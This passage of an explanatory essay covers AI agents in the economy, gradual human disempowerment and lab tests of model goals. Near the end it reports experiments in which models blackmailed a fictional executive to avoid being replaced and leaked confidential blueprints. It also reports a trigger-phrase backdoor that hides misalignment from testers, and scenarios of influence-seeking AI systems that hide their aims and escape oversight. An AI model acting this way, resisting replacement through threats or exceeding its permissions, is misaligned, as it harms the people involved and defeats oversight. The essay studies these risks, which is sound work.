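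Tomašev and colleagues do not predict how fast the transition would happen. New technologies such as electricity took a long time to raise productivity because firms had to reorganise around them, and the need to reorganise could also keep the network of agents sparse for years. If connecting agents became almost effortless, the network could grow faster than people built safeguards for it. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make existing agents much more capable as a group. People might remain part of the network, doing narrow jobs or physical work towards objectives it set.

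People might not notice when this happened, because a developer can test a single model before release but nobody tests the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for clusters of agents that keep working together and exchange a lot of information.

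A generally capable network of agents need not have a goal of its own. Tomašev and colleagues note that groups can have motives distinct from those of their members, and compare networks of agents to corporations. But Drexler argues that a system composed of goal-directed agents need not behave like a single agent. The market for flour processes more information than any baker or miller could, yet nobody thinks it has goals. A patchwork of agents could therefore count as AGI without pursuing non-human goals in the economy.

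To make such networks safer, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. Some of the market rules would have helped with the bakery's stray copy. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would need an unforgeable identifier linking it to a verified legal owner. Agents would deposit money before taking on risky work and forfeit it if they misbehaved. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if, for example, one group suddenly took over an unusual share of the computing power. Some triggers would stay secret so that capable agents couldn't learn to keep just below them.

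Tomašev and colleagues think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect and restrict the exchanges between agents. But the rules would apply only to agents inside a partly closed market, and the stray copy would have good reason to trade outside it. Safety checks also cost money, so unsafe agents could undercut safe ones.

Their case for a patchwork depends on single models having large gaps in their abilities. They cite measurements in which most models had a time horizon below three hours, meaning they failed more often than not at software tasks that take a skilled person longer than that. METR reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If single models keep filling these gaps, a network of models has less to add, although it may still be cheaper.

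The hypothesis also comes close to the single-system account if all the agents are copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues count the easier coordination between copies as an advantage. But copies differ only in their tools and instructions, and if training had given the model a wrong goal, every copy would have it.

### Handing over decisions step by step

Gradual delegation can begin with agents like the bakery's. Suppose the owner takes a day to approve each large order, while a rival chain lets its agent buy butter within seconds of a fall in price. She raises her approval limit from £2,000 to £20,000, and later stops checking at all. Each step is sensible, and going back would cost her money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect the same pressure in most industries, as firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that don't. They also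 expect people to stop training for work they think AI will take over, leaving fewer people able to take the decisions back.

Competition leads people to give up decisions, which could leave them worse off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for work about 60%. Firms produce what households want because households have money, and most households have money because firms need their work. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and unless other income replaced them, firms would produce for whoever had the money instead.

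Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. It could share the proceeds with everyone, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them.

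In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might remain rich on dividends or state payments while directing a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* observes that this kind of risk has no single agent or defining event behind it, so managing it would depend largely on how society adopts AI and supports people's livelihoods.

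Christiano describes how control could fade even while people keep their formal powers. Trial and error works best for results that someone can measure quickly. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime, and an AI system meant to prevent crime could reduce the reports by suppressing complaints. People would correct such measures for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated to correct. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer, and countries that slowed down would fall behind.

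*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a more detailed story, the "production web". Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, then let it replace the managers. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from outside the group. They sell people cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by harm to consumers have no grounds to act against them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

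Critch tells the story several times, with managers automated first in one version and engineers in another, to show that the outcome depends little on who takes which step. In a fast version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company by day 150. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going and she catches up. Making one AI system safer, or closing one company, might therefore change little. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving the agents better preferences.

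In Critch's account, training shapes the companies' objectives, so nobody quite chose them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. If they are right, agents with assigned goals could change markets as much as agents with goals of their own, which counts against the part of the claim that says only agents with their own goals would bring such changes.

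The second half of Christiano's post returns to non-human goals. A system that sought influence would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Instrumental convergence makes this more likely, but training proceeds in small steps and might instil roughly the right goal before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to work. In the economy, influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless. People would gradually delegate more to them, until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The systems would then suddenly stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a major cyberattack.

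### Objections to the gradual account

Competition may select for indifference to people only very slowly. Suppose two groups of firms earn the same rate of return, but one reinvests 99% of its returns while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second will still have grown about 6,900-fold. For Critch's account to hold, indifferent firms would need a larger advantage than a higher saving rate, for example if human review slowed every decision at the other firms. Drexler disputes that as well, arguing that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

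Owners with loyal and competent AI systems could also ask them where the transition was heading. If the systems forecast ruin, governments and companies would have a strong reason to agree on limits, much as nuclear powers have avoided using their weapons on one another. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, because good forecasts have been available for decades, but each country gains from its own emissions and shares the damage with everyone else. Delegation to AI looks more like climate change as long as the losses are slow and uncertain.

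Institutions also respond to some people they can do without. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting works partly because states still need people in other ways. Nobody has been able to test that, because no state has yet managed without its people's work.

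*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because people who were losing their jobs could vote for bans or block data centre construction, and a serious enough crisis could disrupt the chip supply. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance, but that would take time, and people would have more power early on than later.

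### Observations that would favour one account over another

In the single-system account, one developer pulls away from its rivals as AI does more of its research. If competitors keep catching up within months, a decisive advantage becomes less likely. But outsiders could miss a widening gap if the developer kept its best systems for its own use, so sales and public test scores are weaker evidence than inspections inside the companies.

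The most useful test of the patchwork hypothesis would give a mixed team of agents and the best single model the same tasks and budget. Regular wins for the team across many subjects would support the hypothesis, unless the team won simply by using more computing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, which shows that agents can start coordinating without anyone planning it, but a patchwork also needs members with complementary skills.

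Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. A fall in workers' share of income would not by itself show that humans were losing control, because human owners could still be making every important decision. Stronger evidence would be firms that kept human approval steadily losing business to similar firms that dropped it. If customers or insurers paid extra for human approval, that would support Drexler's account, in which AI provides bounded services.

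A long period without serious failures would be hard to interpret, because both Drexler's model and Christiano's story could produce one. In Christiano's story, a society good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized failure before the one it couldn't recover from.

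## What economic models say would change

Wages, prices and spending partly determine whether people would lose influence as AI systems took over their work. Economists study these with formal models, which usually assume that people decide what to buy or at least benefit from the purchases. An AI system with its own goal would break that assumption, and economists have only begun to ask which of their results would still hold.

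### Why prices normally reflect what people want

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what might happen to markets once AI agents do much of the buying and selling. Its benchmark is two theorems that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu helped to establish in the 1950s. The First Welfare Theorem gives conditions under which a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are that no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices, that everything people care about has a price, and that no trade harms outsiders in ways the price leaves out. The second theorem is that society can reach any efficient outcome through the market if it first redistributes wealth.

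To prove the first theorem, suppose another way of sharing out the economy's goods would suit the bakery's owner better and leave everyone else at least as well off. At current prices, her new bundle of goods must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and used the leftover money to make themselves better off. So the new bundles cost more in total than the old ones. But profit-seeking firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new bundles.

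The proof relies on what each person "would have bought". That works only if the person who benefits also makes the choice, or has an agent that chooses exactly as she would. If an agent does the bakery's buying, the owner may go without a better bundle she could afford because the agent preferred something else.

Hadfield and Koh expect that whenever people delegate purchases, what the agent buys will differ somewhat from what they want, since nobody can write down in advance what they would want in every situation. If prices are fixed, the agent's owner ends up with a worse basket of goods, as if she had made a mistake herself. Prices can also stop reflecting what people want. When some of a thousand bakeries' agents overvalue butter and others undervalue it, the errors cancel out and the price hardly moves. But if all the agents run on the same model and overvalue the same brand, its price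 rises and the dairy expands, even though the bakers don't want more of its butter.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of other clones for good matches for the people they represent. When a good match depends on enough characteristics, the clones' small errors matter so much that people do better by meeting just two others in person. In a model by Dai and Koh (2024), however, agents' mistakes can help consumers. The mistakes distort purchases, which changes the demand that sellers face, and prices can fall far enough to outweigh the harm from the mistakes.

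People may have reason to give an agent goals that differ from their own. Someone desperate to sell a house does better with a negotiator who isn't desperate, and an owner can set software to hold out for as long as they like. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, some deals that would help both will fall through.

AI could also change the size of firms. Hadfield and Koh argue that much of what limits a firm's size is human, since managers can't pass on everything they know and employees need supervision. Software can copy what it has learned from one department to another. In one model they cite, falling coordination costs quite suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large ones.

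All of this could happen with agents pursuing goals that people assigned them. If agents had non-human goals, the effects would be harder to predict because, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Economists can estimate how agents' known preference for one marketplace would affect prices, but they can't tell which prices to watch if they don't know what the agents are pursuing.

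### Whose welfare counts

The First Welfare Theorem also takes for granted which participants matter. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the standard version treats people as choosers whose welfare counts and everything else as equipment. Perrier replaces this with four possible statuses for an AI system:

- A tool makes no choices of its own and has no welfare.
- A delegate chooses on behalf of a principal, though its objective may differ from the principal's welfare.
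- An "agent", in Perrier's narrower sense, counts because it acts in the economy as a self-directed decision-maker.
- A welfare subject counts because it is conscious or can suffer, for example, whatever its economic role.

Perrier does not claim that any current system belongs in either of the last two groups. But how a system is classified can decide whether an outcome is efficient. If the stray copy of the bakery's agent, which rents servers for £400 a month, is an "agent" in Perrier's sense, taking the servers away would make a participant worse off. If its welfare doesn't count, the rental is waste, and giving the servers to a hospital would be a pure gain. Perrier's theorem requires somebody to settle these classifications before trading starts, and it can't show which choice is right.

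The stray copy also fits the scheme badly. It isn't a delegate, because it has no principal, and most people would deny that it has welfare. Perrier allows modellers to treat such a system as part of production or as an outside influence on people's welfare. Either treatment is workable but leaves out the copy's decisions about what to buy.

Perrier proves that a version of the theorem still holds under seven conditions. Some are familiar, such as every participant taking prices as given. AI makes others harder to meet. Nobody may alter what other people believe or want without paying for it or being subject to some form of regulation. Every exchange must have a price that reflects quality, origin and liability. And a delegate must either share its principal's objective or face a cost that aligns its choices with that objective.

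The condition on delegates comes close to assuming the problem away, because it requires the agent to choose something the principal would also have chosen. Perrier's estimate of the loss when agents fall short is more useful. Let *W* be the value of an order to the owner, *U* its value by the agent's objective, and *D* = *U* − *W* the gap between them. If the agent picks the order with the highest *U*, then in well-behaved cases

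*W*(best order) − *W*(chosen order) ≤ *D*(chosen order) − *D*(best order) ≤ 2 × the largest gap.

If the agent's valuation of an order is never more than £50 away from the owner's, she loses at most £100 when it picks the wrong one, because it can overrate a poor order by £50 and underrate a good one by £50. A loyal but clumsy agent therefore does limited damage. But an agent that wants servers for itself may put a high value on something worth nothing to her. A loss limit calculated the same way would then be too high to protect her, and her possible loss would depend on how much money the agent can access.

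Perrier accepts that these are ordinary market failures, which economists have long studied in disloyal managers, pollution and used cars with hidden faults, but argues that AI makes them more common and larger. This argument supports a difference of degree between today's agents and later ones. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but this does not show that the market is inefficient.

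Even a guarantee of Pareto efficiency might do little to reassure people, because an outcome can be efficient even when ownership is very unequal. If AI systems counted as participants and owned nearly everything, the outcome could still be efficient, because giving people more would leave those systems with less.

### Machines that make more machines

The September 2025 version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which the theorem fails. In the model, AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended. Prices then fail to direct machines towards useful work. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

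The mutants need only a tendency to multiply, not preferences or plans, so the economic harm doesn't depend on whether that tendency counts as a goal. Bengio similarly suggests that competition could favour systems that keep themselves running. The model describes where an economy would eventually settle if prices alone directed it. But governments that saw the supply of consumer goods shrinking could tax or ban the copying of machines, if they acted while people still controlled enough of the economy to enforce a ban.

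### Cheap work and expensive checking

Telling good machines from bad ones costs money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their account of the transition on two costs. The cost to automate a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the result depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes for mistakes to show, so it falls much more slowly. Together the two costs divide work into four zones:

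| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Longer jobs are harder to check. The bakery's owner can compare an invoice with a delivery note in a minute, but she might need weeks to find out whether a five-year supply contract was a good idea. Catalini and colleagues expect more work to fall into the Runaway Risk Zone as agents take on more of these hard-to-check jobs.

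In these models, the supply of people who can check AI's work also shrinks. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future experts. Senior staff also record what they know in forms that help train their replacements. Using one AI system to check another is cheaper, but both may miss the same mistakes.

A firm might skip a check that society would want. Suppose that checking one piece of an agent's work costs the firm £30 and catches every failure. Suppose also that unchecked work has a 5% chance of failing, and that a failure costs £1,000, of which the firm that deployed the agent bears £200. The check would prevent an expected loss of £50, which is more than it costs, but only £10 of that loss would fall on the firm.

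| | Cost of checking | Expected loss without checking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | £30 | 5% of £200 = £10 | Skip the check |
| Society as a whole | £30 | 5% of £1,000 = £50 | Check |

The firm saves £20 by skipping the check, while other people lose £40 on average. A law that made the firm bear more than £600 of the loss from each failure would change its decision, since 5% of £600 is £30. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason, along with public investment in better ways of checking. Without such measures, they expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output grows very fast but contains less and less of what people wanted.

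The figures in the example don't depend on where the agent's goal came from, and would be the same for a careless agent. A non-human goal could make matters worse if it gave the agent a reason to hide its failures. Suppose the agent hid them well enough that the check caught only 40%. The check would then save society £20 on average but cost £30, so even a firm that bore the full cost of every failure would skip it. Stricter liability could not help until inspection improved.

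Agents that shared a goal would also be more likely to fail together. If a thousand firms each used an unrelated agent for one job, and each job had a 5% chance of failing at a cost of £1,000, about 50 jobs would fail and the total loss would be roughly £50,000. If the firms all used copies of one model that had learned a wrong goal, there might be a 95% chance that no job failed and a 5% chance that they all did, at a cost of £1 million. The average loss is the same, but an insurer would need far larger reserves in the second case. An ordinary software fault in every copy would have the same effect.

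Catalini and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the cost of checking AI agents' work. Automated tests already let programmers check code without reading every line, and firms that can prove their work is sound may win customers from those that can't. Their prediction depends on such tools improving more slowly than the agents.

### How far a shock would spread

A failure does more damage if it spreads from the agents' markets to everyone else's. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, classifies markets of AI agents by their origin and by how permeable their boundaries are. People may plan such a market, or it may emerge spontaneously as they adopt agents. The more permeable the boundary, the more easily events inside the market affect the ordinary economy, and vice versa. The examples in the table are simplified.

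| Origin | Boundary | Example | Likely path of a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Permeable | Agents buy and sell in ordinary markets | Reaches people quickly, with no planned place to stop it |
| Spontaneous | Mostly sealed | Agents trade among themselves because dealing with people is awkward | Stays inside until somebody builds a profitable link |
| Planned | Permeable | Agents use their own currency, which people can exchange for money | Can spread, but operators can slow it at the exchange |
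| Planned | Sealed | Agents trade with play money in a test | Stays inside, as do most of the benefits |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an undesigned, open economy, which belongs in the first row. A fully permeable agent market is the existing economy with agents in it. A completely sealed market would be useful only for experiments, because people couldn't get anything out of it. The researchers are therefore most interested in planned markets with a partial barrier, such as a special currency for agents and human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money.

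A barrier that limits how much of their wealth households hold in the AI agents' market can matter more than the size of a crash there. If assets in that market lose 40% of their value and households hold 2% of their wealth there, they directly lose 0.8% of their wealth. If they hold 30% there, they lose 12%, and people who lose that much tend to cut their spending, which spreads the damage further.

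Nobody sets the permeability of the barrier between the agents' market and the rest of the economy. Each pension fund that invests in that market, or shop that accepts the agents' currency, may gain a little and add only slightly to the general risk. Keeping the barrier therefore requires many separate businesses to give up a profit.

Hadfield and Koh write that markets lost about $1 trillion within 15 minutes in the 2010 flash crash. They cite research finding that automated market makers, programs that stand ready to buy and sell, could bear less risk than traditional ones and so could not absorb the wave of selling.

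A non-human goal would mainly affect how well the barrier holds. A system seeking computing power for its own ends, like the bakery's stray copy, has reason to trade outside a planned market because the people who supply servers and electricity mostly want ordinary money.

### How fast output might grow

Growth models ask how much an economy could produce if AI did the work. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated two extreme futures from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive, mostly by assisting researchers. In "Agent World", it can also replace workers and researchers completely. The difference appears in how each world turns inputs into output:

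Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as buildings and machines, *L* is the number of human workers and *A* is the level of technology. *N* is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. If there are as many agents as workers and each agent does the work of two people, the labour input triples. With capital and technology unchanged, output roughly doubles, because 3^0.65 is about 2.04. In the full model, agents also raise *A* by doing research.

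Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities:

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045, with Tool World as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

A few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average for 2045. If two economies grew steadily at the median rates, one would be only about 1.65 times the size of the other. In about 2% of the simulations, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World, because agents were scarce and not very efficient.

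The number of agents that a unit of computing hardware can support mattered most. Sytsma tried values across a thousandfold range and describes them as highly speculative. Economies where agents made up at least 90% of researchers gained the most. The report gives their growth advantage by 2045 as more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year in different places, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one figure.

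Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem and that the transition causes no unrest or prolonged unemployment. Agents in the model "replicate" only in the sense that firms run more of them as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on one's attitude to risk, to make up for its slower growth until 2045. Sytsma notes that safety could easily be worth that much if the alternative carried a real risk of catastrophe.

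### What people would earn

*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how income would be divided between workers and owners in the distant future, which Sytsma's model does not. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Growth can continue without more "accessory" work, such as crafts or fine dining, but not for long without more "bottleneck" work, which might include producing energy, moving goods and doing science.

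Restrepo shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because any such job left entirely to people would hold back everything else. People can still do some of it, and may keep some accessory work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills, output becomes

*Y* = *B* × (*Q* + *cH*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to do one person's work and *B* is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker adds *Bc* to output and therefore earns *Bc*, however large the economy becomes.

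Suppose there are 100 workers, and one unit of computing power can do one person's work. With 100 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units, output is 50 times higher and workers receive 1% of it, although each earns the same wage as before. The remaining 99% goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo suggests sharing it through universal dividends or by treating computing power as a public resource.

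If AI also does the scientific work, output grows faster than computing power, but it grows explosively only if computing power does. Restrepo's formula for the growth rate of output is *g* × (1 + 1/β), where *g* is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15% a year.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI, because otherwise people could set up a zone without AGI and keep working as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the AGI economy uses up a limited resource that workers also need. Land and energy are obvious candidates, and people struggle to afford both in the "absolute disempowerment" described by Kulveit and colleagues.

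### Who owns the wealth in these models

Of these works, only Perrier's model gives some AI systems both objectives and budgets of their own.

| Work | What an AI system is | Can it have its own goal? | Who owns the wealth or benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Welfare Theorem, standard version | Equipment | No | People |
| Perrier | A tool, delegate, "agent" or welfare subject | Yes, in the last two cases | People and those AI systems |
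| Hadfield and Koh | Usually a buyer or worker for people | Possibly | Mostly people, though they discuss agents with assets in their own name |
| Ely and Szentes, as Hadfield and Koh describe them | A machine that can make copies | Only a tendency to multiply | Eventually no human consumers |
| Catalini and colleagues | Labour that firms deploy | Its output can depart from human intent | Firms gain, and others bear some of the losses |
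| Tomašev and colleagues | Mainly a trader for a user | Usually the user's goal | Users, through their agents |
| Sytsma | An extra worker or researcher | No, by assumption | People, by assumption |
| Restrepo | A way of turning computing power into work | No | The owners of computing power |

Both growth models assume that AI works for people. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this assumption would be a problem if agents' interests diverged from human welfare or if most of the returns went to AI systems. Their growth figures therefore don't apply to AI systems with non-human goals, which would have to be modeled with a different assumption.

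If AI systems pursued non-human goals, this would affect economic growth as well as who gets the money. In Sytsma's simulations, society invests between 20% and 30% of output in capital generally, and between 0.3% and 10% in computing hardware. A system whose only goal was more computing power might invest nearly everything it earned. Output could then grow faster than Sytsma predicts while people received less of it. But if people resisted, for example by refusing to sell the system electricity, output might grow more slowly.

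To illustrate the effect of ownership in Restrepo's model, suppose AI systems come to own 1% of all computing power, which earns a return of 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by 10% a year. People spend 40% of their return and reinvest the rest, so their holdings grow by 6%. The AI systems would own half of all computing power after about 124 years. If the return were 50% and both groups reinvested the same shares as before, it would take about 32 years.

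These figures assume no tax on the AI systems' holdings and no rule against software owning property. Either would change the figures completely. Thrifty people could also keep up with the AI systems. But the calculation involves no theft or deception, and the AI systems' share grows only because they and people want to spend their money on different things. People's own income from computing would rise every year even as their share of the total fell, so they might not notice the decline.

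## Laboratory tests of whether present models have goals of their own

AI systems could come to own half of all computing power through saving and reinvesting only if they kept at it for some purpose that no person gave them. Researchers have begun to test whether current language models have stable purposes of that kind. They have asked models to choose between imagined outcomes, retrained them on narrow tasks to see what else changed, and placed them in fictional companies where following orders would defeat some other aim.

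### What would count as evidence of a goal

If the bakery's agent once rents a server that nobody asked for, it may have made a mistake. It is more likely to have a goal if it does the same when the owner rewords her instructions or moves it to another shop, and more likely still if it keeps renting servers for months. But if it stops when somebody deletes its notes, the goal was stored in the notes rather than in the model.

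An agent that rents servers only when it has money left over may just have a habit. Accepting worse butter prices to afford them is stronger evidence of a goal, because the agent is giving something up. The evidence is stronger still if the agent keeps renting them after its owner forbids it.

But an agent could do all of this for a goal that a person gave it. Anyone looking for a non-human goal also has to show that it didn't come from the prompt, which most experiments so far have struggled to do.

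### Choices between imagined outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often each outcome was chosen.

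They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which captures how much the model wavers. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. Preferences are coherent to the extent that one set of utilities predicts choices the researchers left out of the fitting.

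Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. Omohundro expected advanced systems to lose circular preferences, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular, compared with the 25% that random answers would give. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

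GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. The results on power matter more for markets. Regardless of size, models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them non-coercive power, which would presumably include wealth. The larger models tended to be strongly averse to coercive power.

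The exchange rates are less reliable than they look because small shifts in the models' answers can change them a lot. The researchers fitted a curve *U* = *a* ln(*N*) + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. With *a* = 1, a difference of 2.3 in *b* gives a rate of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one.

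Forcing a choice can also distort the results. Presenting each pair of options in both orders means that a model that always answers "A" comes out as indifferent. But a model that would rather not rank lives by nationality cannot say so, and GPT-4o may deny valuing lives differently by nationality when asked directly. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' stated preferences were highly unstable when the question format changed. *Utility Engineering* therefore shows coherence within one question format, which is weaker than the consistency a goal requires. The choices also had no consequences for the models.

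Larger models had similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training text overlapped. If so, the preferences came from what people wrote, although nobody chose to put them into the models.

### How steadily models pursue anything

A model with a goal of its own would have to pursue it steadily, and researchers can measure steadiness using goals they assign to the model. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) compared how well models did on a task with how well their skill at its parts predicted they would do. For example, a model might be able to measure blocks accurately but build a poor tower because it didn't measure them properly. Most of the models failed to make full use of their skills, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference.

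*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at whether models' errors point in a consistent direction. A purchasing agent that secretly favoured one dairy would err towards that dairy every time, whereas a muddled agent's errors would be inconsistent. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. This is evidence against hidden goals explaining most failures, but a model could be erratic on hard problems and still have a steady preference about something else.

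### Broad changes from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes and not mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class, even though the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

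In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. The model then gave misaligned answers mostly when the prompt included the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules for one narrow task. They found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict its later scores on particular questions. This suggests that the training draws on tendencies the model already has.

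These experiments support Bengio's worry that developers could produce a bad system by accident. They are weaker evidence that models have goals of their own, because a model that recommends enslaving humanity in one answer and gives ordinary advice in the next four isn't pursuing a goal.

### Blackmail and leaks at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learns from emails that an executive will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In another, a supposed competitor asks the agent for confidential blueprints. The agent can send emails without approval, and nobody tells it to blackmail anyone or leak anything.

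The researchers varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether its prompt gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The table gives the results for some of the models, with 100 runs in each cell.

| Model | Blackmail: assigned goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: assigned goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
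| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

With neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

GPT-4.1 is a clear example of harm done for an assigned goal, because it blackmailed the executive in most runs when it had a goal to protect and never when it didn't. Harmful behavior didn't require a particular goal. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents at least occasionally under each of eight assigned goals, which were arranged in opposing pairs. The rate ranged from 84% of runs for individual autonomy to 2% for putting ethical principles first. An agent that leaks for either side of an argument is behaving like the bakery's agent in case (b), which breaks rules to carry out its instructions.

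The results in the middle column are harder to explain that way. The researchers assigned no goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities and work better. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. It seems to have been trying to keep itself running, but some models' written reasoning suggested that they distrusted the executive or thought the company would suffer without them. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

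Direct prohibitions helped only partly. When Opus 4 had an assigned goal and faced a threat, an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and an instruction not to disclose confidential information cut its leak rate from 96% to 75%. Such disobedience would suggest that the model had a goal of its own, but the prompt also told it to serve American interests, and breaking the prohibitions was a way of following that instruction.

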